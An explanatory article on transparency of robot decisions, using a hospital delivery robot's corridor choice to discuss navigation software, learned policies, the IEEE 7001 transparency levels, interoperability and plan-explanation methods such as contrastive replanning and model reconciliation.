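# Transparency of robot decisions: what to disclose, to whom, and how interoperability standards help

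## How robots decide and what disclosing a decision means

A robot senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves. Transparency of robot decisions concerns the second step. It covers what a robot's makers and operators can disclose about why it moved as it did, to whom, and in what form. The question has become practical because robots now share buildings with people who have no part in running them. Diligent Robotics, of Austin, Texas, builds Moxi, a wheeled robot that fetches lab samples, linen and medication for nurses. The company said Moxi was in 25 US hospitals, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* (February 2026).

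Suppose a robot of the same kind is due to make a delivery through corridor A, which is 40 m long. At the junction its detector, the program that picks out objects in camera images, reports a bed in the way with confidence 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot switches to corridor B, which is 65 m long, and brushes against a visitor there. The nurse waiting for the delivery may ask why it is late, and the visitor may ask why the robot touched her. These questions are about different decisions, and the answers are in different parts of the software.

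### From camera to wheels

Most delivery robots divide the work among separate programs. Nav2, an open-source navigation system, is a useful example because its documentation is public. Its developers say more than 300 companies use it. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) introduced Nav2 and described a test in which two robots using it traveled a total of 37.4 miles among students on a university campus.

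In the first stage, perception, cameras and laser scanners deliver raw measurements, and a detector turns some of them into labels such as "bed". Macenski and colleagues left the detection of moving objects to add-ons chosen to suit the building, so the hospital robot's bed detector would be one of these. At this stage the robot's operator could disclose the image, the label, the score of 0.62 and the runner-up label. The score is a probability only if the detector is right about 62 times in 100 when it reports 0.62, which developers have to check separately.

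The robot then combines its measurements into an estimate of its surroundings. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes this estimate as a costmap, a flat grid in which each cell is unknown, free, occupied or "inflated", which means it has a raised cost because an obstacle is near. One layer of the grid holds the fixed walls, and another holds recent sensor readings, which fade with time. A separate program estimates where the robot is on the map. Building the grid discards much of what a person would want to know. The cell where the bed stands holds a cost, but not the word "bed" or the figure 0.62. A useful disclosure would therefore include the grid at that moment, the robot's estimated position, and the rule that turned a detection into an occupied cell.

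A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a stated goal. For a whole task, the sequence might be to collect the item, travel and hand it over. Nav2 organises such steps in a behaviour tree, a branching plan of actions and fallbacks that developers write in advance. The tree in the campus trial requested a new route once a second. If no route existed, it cleared old obstacles from the map and tried again. If the problem persisted, it made the robot spin in place and then wait. Operators can disclose which branch was active and which step had failed, and people can understand this information because developers wrote the tree in readable steps. But clearing the obstacles also erases the evidence the robot has just acted on, unless another program has saved a copy.

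The motion planner searches the grid for the path with the lowest score. With corridor A closed, only corridor B remains. The natural disclosure is both corridors with their scores, because someone who asks "why B?" usually means "why B and not A?".

Even here, the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose one developer treats any detection above 0.5 as a closed corridor. At 0.62, corridor A is closed and the robot takes B. Another developer treats the confidence as a probability *p* and compares expected distances. If the bed stands 20 m in, a robot that tries corridor A and finds it shut must drive 20 m in, 20 m back and then the 65 m of corridor B, which makes 105 m. The expected distance by way of A is

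40(1 − *p*) + 105*p* = 40 + 65*p*,

or 80.3 m at *p* = 0.62, so corridor B again wins. Yet the distance-weighing robot switches at any *p* above about 0.385, while the threshold robot needs more than 0.5. At a confidence of 0.45 they would go different ways. Nobody in the corridor could tell them apart on the day of the incident, and "there was a bed in the way" would sound equally good for both. A faithful explanation, one that names what in fact caused the action, has to come from inside the software.

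In the last stage, motor control, a controller uses a small, local map to turn the path into speed and steering commands. The facts that can be disclosed are the commanded speed, the clearance the robot was meant to keep and the distance to the nearest obstacle it had registered. The answer to the visitor's question probably lies in this stage, or in perception if the sensors missed her. The choice of corridor explains only why the robot was near her at all.

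Disclosure from a single stage can mislead, because each stage relies on the output of earlier ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner started to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The planner's log alone might have shown an orderly manoeuvre.

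### When training replaces the chain

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map what a robot senses to what it does next. It can replace one step in the chain from sensing to acting, or nearly all of them. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements, replace the most steps. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts them with older systems that kept perception, planning and control separate. *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) writes the basic design as *A*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), where the model π takes the observation *o* at time *t* and returns a short run of actions *A*.

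π usually consists of a "backbone", which encodes the scene and the instruction as numbers, and an "action head", which converts those numbers into motor commands. OpenVLA, an openly available model of this type, has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes competence as stored in "frozen weights" and not in a program that someone could inspect. RT-2, an earlier model, outputs its actions as text tokens, but these encode movements and contain no reasons.

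If the hospital robot ran on such a policy, the policy would take in images and output wheel speeds. The robot might still turn into corridor B, but the policy would not need to mark a cell as occupied or represent two routes of 40 m and 65 m, and quite possibly would not produce the 0.62. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers experiments with an industrial arm, lists among the drawbacks of this approach an internal decision process that is less transparent than in a modular system.

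This contrast is easy to overstate. The bed detector in the older chain is usually a neural network too, so no one can read its code to find out why it returned 0.62 instead of 0.40. Some vision-language-action models first produce object outlines or grasping points that a person can look at, and others pair a slow reasoning model with a fast one that moves the robot. Experimenters have to test whether such intermediate output actually controls the movement, and researchers can also probe the networks directly.

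Hospital robots are also getting learned components. In August 2026 Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out Moxi 2.0 with what it calls a World Model. The company says this software learns from the experience of its whole fleet and is designed to improve navigation, among other things, but does not say how much of the route-finding is learned. If the software changes as the fleet learns, an account of what a robot did has to refer to the version it was running at the time.

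### Transparency, explainability, traceability

People use "transparency" loosely. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that defines it as a transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. Because designers count as a source, a manual or a test report can be part of a robot's transparency. A truthful list of the robot's sensors would not by itself make the turn into corridor B transparent, because the list does not explain what caused the turn.

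Explainability, in the same draft, is the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to people without expertise. That makes it a part of transparency. "I took the other corridor because a bed seemed to be in the way" belongs to it, while a saved costmap does not, however much an engineer could learn from one. Winfield and colleagues add that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent, and the two developers' robots at the junction bear that out. (The standard separates five groups of recipients and sets levels of disclosure for each.)

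Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a system did and what led to it. The European Commission's expert group on AI named it as one element of transparency, alongside explainability and communication. For the hospital robot, traceability depends on whether the grid, the detection and the software version were kept after the robot moved on.

Disclosing everything can give people more data than they can use. A hospital floor 50 m square, divided into 5 cm cells, makes a grid of one million cells. If the hospital sent the visitor one copy a second during a one-minute trip, that would be 60 million values, not counting camera images. Control software can also produce too much data to follow. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, note that a robot running a reactive plan may call the plan's elements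 thousands of times a minute. They cite a field study by Tullio and colleagues in which people without technical training neither understood nor retained information from inputs such as sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning. The visitor's difficulty would therefore come more from the kind of information disclosed than from a lack of ability.

The mismatch is starker with a learned policy. Its developers could hand over all 7 billion parameters and the images from the corridor. An engineer with suitable hardware could then run the decision again and might learn a good deal by changing the images, but the visitor would still not know why the robot acted as it did. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that showing all information to all users can make a system unusable, and that developers should offer different levels of detail to different people.

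### Exchanging data and exchanging meaning

Some recipients are machines. The hospital may run robots from several makers under one fleet manager, which is software that assigns them tasks and routes. The fleet manager needs data on whether corridor A is passable. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange information and use it correctly; using the information correctly is the harder part.

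Suppose the robot sends a message with two coordinates, the state "occupied" and the number 0.62. If both makers have agreed on the format, the fleet manager can read every field, but it still can't tell exactly what the values mean. An occupied cell could contain a wall, which will be there tomorrow, a bed, which a porter may move in ten minutes, or a person. Another maker's detector may report 0.62 in situations where this one reports 0.9. The coordinates also need a shared origin. Robots that run on ROS, the message-passing software beneath Nav2, follow a convention that fixes the names and order of their coordinate frames, so that programs within one robot interpret positions consistently. The convention does not give different makers' maps the same origin.

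Syntactic interoperability means agreement on the format of a message, and semantic interoperability means agreement on what its contents refer to. Without the second, a fleet manager can receive a perfectly formatted message that it cannot interpret, much like the visitor with her 60 million values. The main tools for semantic interoperability are formal vocabularies, or ontologies.

### Where the demand came from

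Official calls for robot transparency began with a narrower concern, that people might be misled about what a robot is. In September 2010 two UK research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. The rules went online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The fourth rule opposes deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and ends with "instead their machine nature should be transparent." The drafters were thinking of an owner who grows attached to a robot toy, and a manufacturer who then claims that the toy has needs that cost money. They wanted anyone who deals with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what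 it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggested bar-codes and a public register for this purpose, admitted that this rule had been the hardest to word, and did not intend any of the five as hard-and-fast law.

A label giving the hospital robot's maker and purpose would satisfy most of that principle, but the visitor would learn nothing from it about corridor B. Theodorou and colleagues observe that even online documentation counts under the principle's wording, which leaves the user to find and understand it. They nonetheless conclude that the principle requires access to a robot's ordinary decision-making. Neither the text nor the drafters' commentary supports so broad a reading, though requiring such access is a reasonable proposal in itself.

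The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the procedure file. The resolution asked the European Commission for a directive but did not itself impose duties on manufacturers. In paragraph 12, Parliament held that whenever AI contributes to a decision with a substantive impact on someone's life, somebody must be able to give the rationale for it. It also held that it must always be possible to reduce the system's computations to "a form comprehensible by humans", and that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including "the logic that contributed to its decisions".

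Those sentences fit the older chain of programs fairly well. A recorder could store the detection, the grid, the active branch of the tree and the two route costs, and that file would contain the logic. With a vision-language-action model, a recorder can store the inputs, the outputs and the version of the weights, but there may be no separate logic to record. It is also unclear whether choosing a corridor counts as a decision with a substantive impact on someone's life, and hardly anyone would have thought so before the robot touched the visitor.

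The European Parliament considered interoperability mostly in terms of markets and function. Members called for open standards to keep buyers from being locked into proprietary systems and to let robots communicate with each other. The annex adds that the interoperability of network-connected robots that interact "should be ensured". Under the same heading, it calls for access to source code, input data and construction details when investigators need them after an accident. None of these passages distinguishes between using the same data format and agreeing on what the data means.

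The annex also contains a model licence for designers, which is more modest in tone than paragraph 12. Under the licence, designers should ensure that a robot's decision-making steps can be reconstructed, and build in tracing tools that help explain its behaviour, "even if limited", at levels suited to experts, operators and users.

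## Five kinds of recipient and the disclosure levels of IEEE 7001

The model licence called for disclosure suited to different people but did not specify what each of them should get. IEEE 7001 specifies this by dividing recipients into five groups, giving each group a scale from 0 to 5, and tying the levels to features that an assessor can look for. The IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and published it the following March (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, chaired the working group and was lead author of the 2021 paper on the draft standard.

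The draft covers any system that can make decisions in response to data or a stimulus, with varying degrees of human involvement. This includes robots, loan software and chatbots, whether or not they use machine learning. The draft's requirements are general because they must apply to all of these systems.

### The five groups

Winfield was already using the five groups in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), where he called them a work in progress. An incident with the hospital delivery robot could involve all five.

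The nurse is a user. Users need a simple way to learn what the robot is doing and why, and Winfield and colleagues also want them to be able to predict what it will do next. The visitor belongs to the group called the public and bystanders. For this group, the draft starts from a rule that the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed in 2016: people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the robot collects on people around it.

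Safety certifiers examine the robot's design and tests for evidence that its makers built it correctly and that it suits its purpose. At the lowest level they get documents, including a technical specification. At higher levels they may get source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. If the robot learns, these levels may also include details of what its training data contained and where the data came from.

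Accident investigators need a record of the events that led up to the contact in corridor B and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret what the investigators find. They may also ask how the manufacturer runs its business, for example whether it holds a quality-management certificate or carried out an ethical risk assessment. An ethical risk assessment is a structured search for the harms a robot might cause, including psychological and social ones.

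Designers, manufacturers and operators apply the standard and are not among the five kinds of recipient. The draft treats the other groups as the standard's beneficiaries.

### What an assessor looks for

The working group had to find something to measure, because transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. It started from the observation that what an investigator can find out about the events leading to an accident ranges from nothing to a very detailed timeline. Thresholds can divide that range into levels. Each level describes a property of the robot or its documents, and the assessor decides whether the property is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues describe the choice of five levels as a compromise between fine gradation and differences that people can discern.

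The group also decided that the levels should push designers beyond existing practice rather than describe it. Level 1 requires things that well-designed systems already had or could easily add. The higher levels require more, and some depended on techniques that were still research topics in 2021. The table gives two of the five scales as they appear in the 2021 paper, which abbreviated them from the draft and covered only robots.

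| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
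| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in speech or text | As level 2, in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | As level 3, plus the reasons for high-level decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, plus tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The published standard seems to differ from this draft in at least one place. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, so the working group presumably filled the empty row for users. The general order looks the same. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, says the standard calls for documentation at the lower levels and responses to users' queries at the higher ones. Neither account establishes the exact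 wording of the levels, so a manufacturer should take that from the published edition, which IEEE offers free of charge.

Most of the draft's scales are cumulative. On the investigators' scale, each level above 2 adds to the same log. A log that meets level 4 contains sensor readings, decisions and the reasons for them, so an assessor can describe it with the number 4. The levels of the users' scale describe separate products, so a robot could explain its last action aloud but have no manual. An assessor therefore has to list every level the robot meets for users, such as "1, 3", because the nurse could not tell from a 3 alone whether the robot had a manual.

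### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

An assessor can apply the levels to an existing robot in what the draft calls a System Transparency Assessment. A designer can also choose levels in advance, in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each process with an invented product.

RoboTED is a Wi-Fi-connected teddy bear that can shuffle and crawl. Its chatbot runs partly on remote servers, and it recognises faces through cameras in its eyes. In an earlier ethical risk assessment, Winfield and Katie Winkle found that someone might trip over it, that hackers might get into it, and that a child might come to believe it cared for them. They also found that it kept no log, which would make an accident nearly impossible to investigate. They recommended a recorder, and the transparency assessment assumes that the makers have added one.

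The bear then meets levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual that covers the risks and the family gets an interactive online guide. It meets level 1 for the public because it announces itself as a robot when it wakes. It meets level 2 for the other three groups because certifiers have a European toy-safety certificate and descriptions of how the makers validated the bear, investigators have the log, and lawyers can see the ethical risk assessment.

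Without the recorder, the bear would have scored 0 for investigators. Even with it, there might be no official investigator to read the log. Winfield and Studley (2023) point out in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that no accident investigation agency is responsible for robot accidents in private homes.

The second invented case is closer to the delivery robot. nextVac, a maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners, wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes, and it writes a transparency specification before it designs the product. It requires levels 1 and 2 for users, which mean a manual and an interactive guide. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner will have few behaviours, and lights and sounds will indicate each one. It also requires levels 1 and 2 for the public, so the cleaner must show where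 its sensors are, and the company must publish what data it stores and why. Certifiers get level 3, which adds a simulation of the robot. Lawyers get level 4, which includes complete audit trails of the company's quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance.

For investigators, nextVac chooses level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions, and goes no higher because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. Written reasons like this are probably the most useful part of the exercise, since a hospital can challenge them before anyone builds the robot.

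This entry is also flawed because, read strictly, it required a level that nextVac could not then have reached. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard, and Winfield and colleagues observe that none existed for robots in general. The specification mentions decisions but no format. A draft open standard for recorders in social robots appeared in 2022.

### Levels for the delivery robot

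Under the draft, designers should use an ethical risk assessment to guide their choice of level. The draft has no formula for converting a risk into a level, so two careful designers could choose different ones. The last column below is one defensible specification for the delivery robot.

| Recipient | RoboTED | nextVac cleaner | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
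| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The risk for users is a late or missing delivery, which matters when the item is medication. A nurse who learns that the robot took a detour can decide whether to wait or fetch the item herself, which justifies the "why" function. The interactive guide would be nice to have, but a manual and some training should be enough for staff who only load and unload the robot. Since the users' scale is not cumulative, the specification can skip level 2.

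Visitors and patients didn't choose to deal with the robot, and some of them could fall if it brushed against them. They need to see that it is a machine and what it is doing, and to know that its cameras are recording. Certifiers should get at least the information they get from nextVac, because this robot crosses the building among people all day. If parts of it learn, the specification should add a description of the training data, regardless of which level that meets.

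The investigators' level is harder to choose. One developer's robot treats any detection above 0.5 as a closed corridor, and the other's compares expected distances. With the bed detected at 0.62, both robots choose corridor B, so a level 3 log would contain the same decision for each. A level 4 log would distinguish them, because it would show either that 0.62 exceeded 0.5 or that 80.3 m exceeded 65 m. But the visitor wants to know why the robot touched her, and a level 2 log already contains the speed commands and laser readings that bear on that. The argument for level 4, even after one light contact, is that the robot applies the same rule at every junction, so a poor rule could keep sending it into crowded corridors.

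nextVac stopped at level 3 partly because its cleaner would not learn. By the same logic a robot that learns should go to level 4, which is where it will have most trouble, because a learned policy may hold no separate reason for the log to store. The hospital could insist on a conventional planner for the choice of corridor, or it could accept level 3 and have the manufacturer state the gap in writing. While conventional planners can choose between two corridors perfectly well, the first option seems better.

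Lawyers need Level 4 because the software changes. If the manufacturer updates the robot as its fleet learns, an expert witness will need an audit trail to establish which version the company had approved on the day. The levels can also go out of date. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, discusses whether an update to one component means certifying the whole system again, and proposes that assessors treat an AI system and its explanation tool as one unit. An assessment of the delivery robot should therefore name the software version it applies to.

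### What compliance leaves open

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group. With five groups and six levels for each, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations, and all comply except the one with level 0 for every group. A manual that explains how the robot behaves is enough to comply, and Winfield and colleagues expect nearly every robot on sale to have one.

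They reply that nobody should describe a system simply as compliant, because that would be misleading, and that the correct description gives the result for each group along with the evidence. They add that the minimum might be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use, but that a safety-critical one will generally need more. This is a fair answer for a hospital that asks for all five results, but it gives less protection to a buyer who sees only the word "compliant" in a brochure.

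The second weakness is that the assessor checks whether a feature is there, although the draft's definition requires information to be honest and meaningful to its recipient. Suppose the delivery robot has a "why" button that always answers "there was a bed in the way". If that answer were false, it would breach the honesty requirement, but the assessor would have to look inside the software to catch it. The nurse could also fail to learn anything useful from a true answer. To find out, someone would have to ask nurses what they understood, or have them predict the robot's next choice.

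Checking for presence still has an advantage, because two assessors will usually agree on whether a button exists, whereas the result of a comprehension test depends on who takes it and what they already know. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group sometimes struggled to foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to say what the standard should require. The group's members also disagreed over whether explanations were desirable, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and may add errors that a plain log would not contain. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. A robot could therefore gain a level while making its users worse at judging when to rely on it.

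More disclosure can also conflict with privacy and security, so the highest level is not automatically the best one. The bear's explanations might reveal personal details about its owner. If a visitor asked the delivery robot why it had stopped at a particular door, a full answer might disclose that the patient inside was waiting for a drug.

For learned systems, several of the upper levels required methods that were not ready in 2021. Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is still worth having, especially if it exposes this gap. They are right as long as the manufacturer publishes the low score. The standard is less helpful to someone who wants to raise that score. In 2017 Winfield expected the standard to recommend ways to fix shortcomings, but IEEE's published scope excludes advice on how to design transparency into a system.

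*Bridging the Transparency Gap* predicts that industry's influence will lead standards bodies to favour transparency that serves compliance over transparency that empowers users. The low pass mark in IEEE 7001 fits that prediction, but the working group's decision to set most levels above current practice does not.

### Recipients outside the five groups

Other documents list different recipients. The summary of a 2025 technical specification on explainability from ISO/IEC (2025), the joint committee of two international standards bodies, names users, developers, providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, "subjects" and public authorities. The visitor might count as a subject. The summary doesn't list accident investigators or lawyers separately, but it includes developers and integrators among the people who need information, whereas IEEE 7001 treats them as sources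 of it. The ISO/IEC list would better serve a hospital's integrator, who has to make one firm's robot work with another firm's lifts.

Such differences are common. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, including the EU's AI Act and IEEE 7000, a companion standard on ethics in system design. Nearly all contained transparency requirements, but they differed considerably in the intended audiences and the information those audiences should receive.

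*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a single scale for a whole system, also from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system detects when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it without a request. That would suit the visitor better than a button she doesn't know about. At level 5, it can explain all its behaviour, including hypothetical behaviour, to every relevant group, including end users, developers and "other systems". One score is easier to quote than five, but it would hide unevenness like that in the bear's results.

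That last entry has no counterpart in IEEE 7001, whose published scope excludes the transparency of one system to another. The fleet manager that relies on data about whether corridor A is passable is therefore not a recipient under the standard. A robot could reach the top of all five scales and still send messages that no other maker's software can interpret. The scope does include interactions between subsystems within one autonomous system. A hospital that bought its robots and fleet manager as a single product could perhaps argue that the messages between them fall under the standard. The argument would be much weaker for products from several makers, although misunderstandings are most likely there.

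### Use since publication

Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether it is applied to real systems and whether specialised versions develop for fields such as healthcare or vehicles. There is little evidence of either. Catalogues still listed IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) as the current edition in August 2026, and IEEE's page showed no active projects for the working group in late 2025. Recent work cites the standard, including *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) and Yang and colleagues (July 2026). But published assessments of real robots are hard to find, and the bear and the cleaner remain the clearest worked examples. Some companies may have carried out assessments and kept them private.

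Standards are voluntary unless a regulation requires them, as Winfield and Studley note, but a contract can also make them binding. The hospital could write the levels for its delivery robot into the purchase agreement and require a new assessment with every major software release.

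## How a robot can explain an action to its user

The specification for the delivery robot requires a "why" function, which is level 3 on the users' scale of IEEE 7001. Developers can build one most directly for a robot that works from an explicit plan or rules. Such a robot stores its goal, rules and estimate of the surroundings as separate items, so a program can look them up and put them into a sentence.

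### Reading the answer off the plan

Suppose the nurse asks "why did you do that?" after the robot turns into corridor B. To answer, the program needs the robot's goal (bring medication to the ward), the rule that applied (stay out of any corridor that the detector reports as blocked with confidence above 0.5), and the belief that triggered the rule. A belief here is an entry in the robot's estimate of its surroundings, in this case "bed in corridor A, 0.62". A fixed template can turn these into the answer "I was bringing your medication. I stay out of a corridor if my detector is more than 50% confident that something blocks it, and it was 62% confident of a bed in corridor A."

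This explanation is clumsy, but the nurse can check each part of it. If she has just walked down corridor A and found it empty, the robot's belief was wrong. If she thinks 50% is too low a threshold when the load is urgent, she disagrees with the rule, which only the hospital or the developer can change.

Behaviour trees like Nav2's suit this method because their steps have names. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Han and colleagues that regroups a tree into a goal, subgoals, the steps towards them and single actions. Templates then turn the part relevant to the user's question into an answer. The delivery robot could explain a turn by naming the subgoal above it ("to reach the ward by another corridor"), and if the user asked the reason for that subgoal, it could name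 the goal above it.

Choosing which beliefs to mention is harder. At the junction the robot also has a battery level, a position and a speed limit. A program can find the beliefs that mattered by changing them one at a time and rerunning the decision. Without the bed, the robot takes corridor A, but with a lower battery it still takes B, so the explanation should mention only the bed. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) takes a similar approach, building explanations from a tree's structure and a model of the robot's state. Changing one belief at a time can miss a cause, though. If corridor A contained both a bed and a locked fire door, removing either one would leave the corridor blocked, so the program would miss both causes unless it also tested combinations.

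### "Why B and not A?"

The nurse is probably asking a narrower question, namely why the robot did not come the short way. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil. Alan Garfinkel illustrated it with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all.

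*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of whether people ask contrastive questions about plans. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about plans in three scenarios. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 of the 168 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan.

That figure depends partly on the classification. In 75 cases the participant asked why an action was in the plan, and the foil was the plan without it. Only 35 questions compared one action with another at a given point, as the nurse's did. The study was also about people who know the planning model well, and hospital staff probably don't. Still, very few participants asked how the planner worked, which seems a good reason to begin by answering "why" questions.

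A user may ask a contrastive question, which is why the robot chose one action rather than another. Krarup and colleagues answer it by adding the user's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint and running the same planner again. The user sees the new plan beside the old one and can add further constraints until she is satisfied or is sure that her own plan is better.

The two robots behaved identically at the junction, but a user can tell them apart by their contrastive answers. For the robot that compares expected distances, forcing the plan through corridor A gives an expected distance of 80.3 m, compared with 65 m for corridor B. It can answer: "Corridor A would probably have taken longer, about 80 m on average, because I might have had to turn back." For the robot with the 0.5 threshold, forcing the plan through corridor A gives no plan at all, since its map shows the corridor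 as closed. A useful program would then remove the bed from the map and plan again. The robot now chooses corridor A, at 40 m, so the accurate answer is that it would have come that way if it had not registered a bed.

Krarup and colleagues point out that their replanning method cannot answer questions about how the planner searches, because it doesn't depend on which planner the robot uses. The method also needs a shared vocabulary. If the nurse asks about "the short way", some program has to work out that she means corridor A. But a planner that stops searching early may return a poor route, and forcing the user's alternative can expose that, so an experienced porter might find a better route this way.

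### Closing the gap between two models

A comparison of distances won't satisfy a nurse who believes that corridor A is clear. The robot's detour will look like a mistake until she knows that its model of the building differs from hers. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) focuses the explanation on this difference.

They define a model *M* as the available actions (with their conditions, effects and costs), a starting state and a goal. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in that model, and it is infinite if the plan would not reach the goal. *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot plans with its own model *M*ᴿ, while the user judges the plan with hers, *M*ᴴ. The robot's plan π\* is optimal in its own model, so *C*(π\*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ). It needs explaining when

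*C*(π\*, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ),

which means that the user can see what looks like a cheaper way.

Now write each model as a list of single facts, Γ(*M*). An explanation is a set of changes to the user's list, each of which brings it closer to the robot's, and *M*′ is her model after the changes. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is now the best one she can see, *C*(π\*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′). Among the complete explanations, the algorithm looks for the one that makes

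|Γ(*M*′) Δ Γ(*M*ᴴ)|

as small as possible. The symbol Δ picks out the facts that are in one list but not the other, so the expression counts the changes. Chakraborti and colleagues call the result a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose the nurse doesn't know about the bed, which the threshold robot treats as closing corridor A. She also believes that corridor B still has a manual door, which would delay the robot by the time it takes to drive 10 m, but the hospital has since made it automatic. The table shows what she would conclude after each possible explanation.

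| What the robot tells her | Cost of A in her model | Cost of B in her model | Best route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 75 | A |
| The door is automatic | 40 | 65 | A |
| A bed blocks corridor A | No route | 75 | B |
| Both | No route | 65 | B |

Telling her about the bed is enough, so the algorithm would do only that and leave her mistaken about the door. This keeps the answer short but can cause trouble later. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. A user who knows neither requirement sees the robot tuck its arm for no apparent reason. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm makes the plan look sensible. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because nobody has told her that tucking the arm lowers the torso too. If the robot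 had given a longer explanation with two well-chosen facts, the plan would still look sensible to her. A longer explanation may be better for a nurse who works with the same robot every day.

The search starts from the user's model, tries changes and uses a planner to check after each one whether the robot's plan has become optimal. Ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. On one test problem, restacking toy blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of differences, so faster computers are only a limited help. A robot at a corridor junction has few differences to consider, but one explaining a whole shift's schedule would need the approximations the same paper proposes.

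A more awkward assumption is that the robot already has the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues supply it and acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. The delivery robot could start by assuming that the user knows the hospital's floor plan and believes every corridor is clear. That is probably close enough for most detours, but it would be wrong for a nurse who had just helped push the bed. Even with the right model, several minimal explanations may be equally short, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of them more than others.

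Every change has to agree with the robot's own model, which rules out deliberate lies. Without that condition, as the 2017 paper notes, the same search could find convenient falsehoods. An explanation that meets the condition can still be false. If the detector mistook a linen cart's shadow for a bed, the algorithm would bring the nurse's correct picture of corridor A closer to the robot's incorrect one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the user corrects the robot instead, and a hospital should require this.

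### Testing the method on people

These algorithms had run only on computers until Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested them on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with nearly the same title. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which the robot's map showed rubble blocking some paths that were open on the human commander's map.

In one experiment, 22 participants played the robot's role and annotated a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 routes. Those who were free to choose mostly marked every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most participants produced minimally complete explanations without having heard of the idea.

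In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly chose correctly. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

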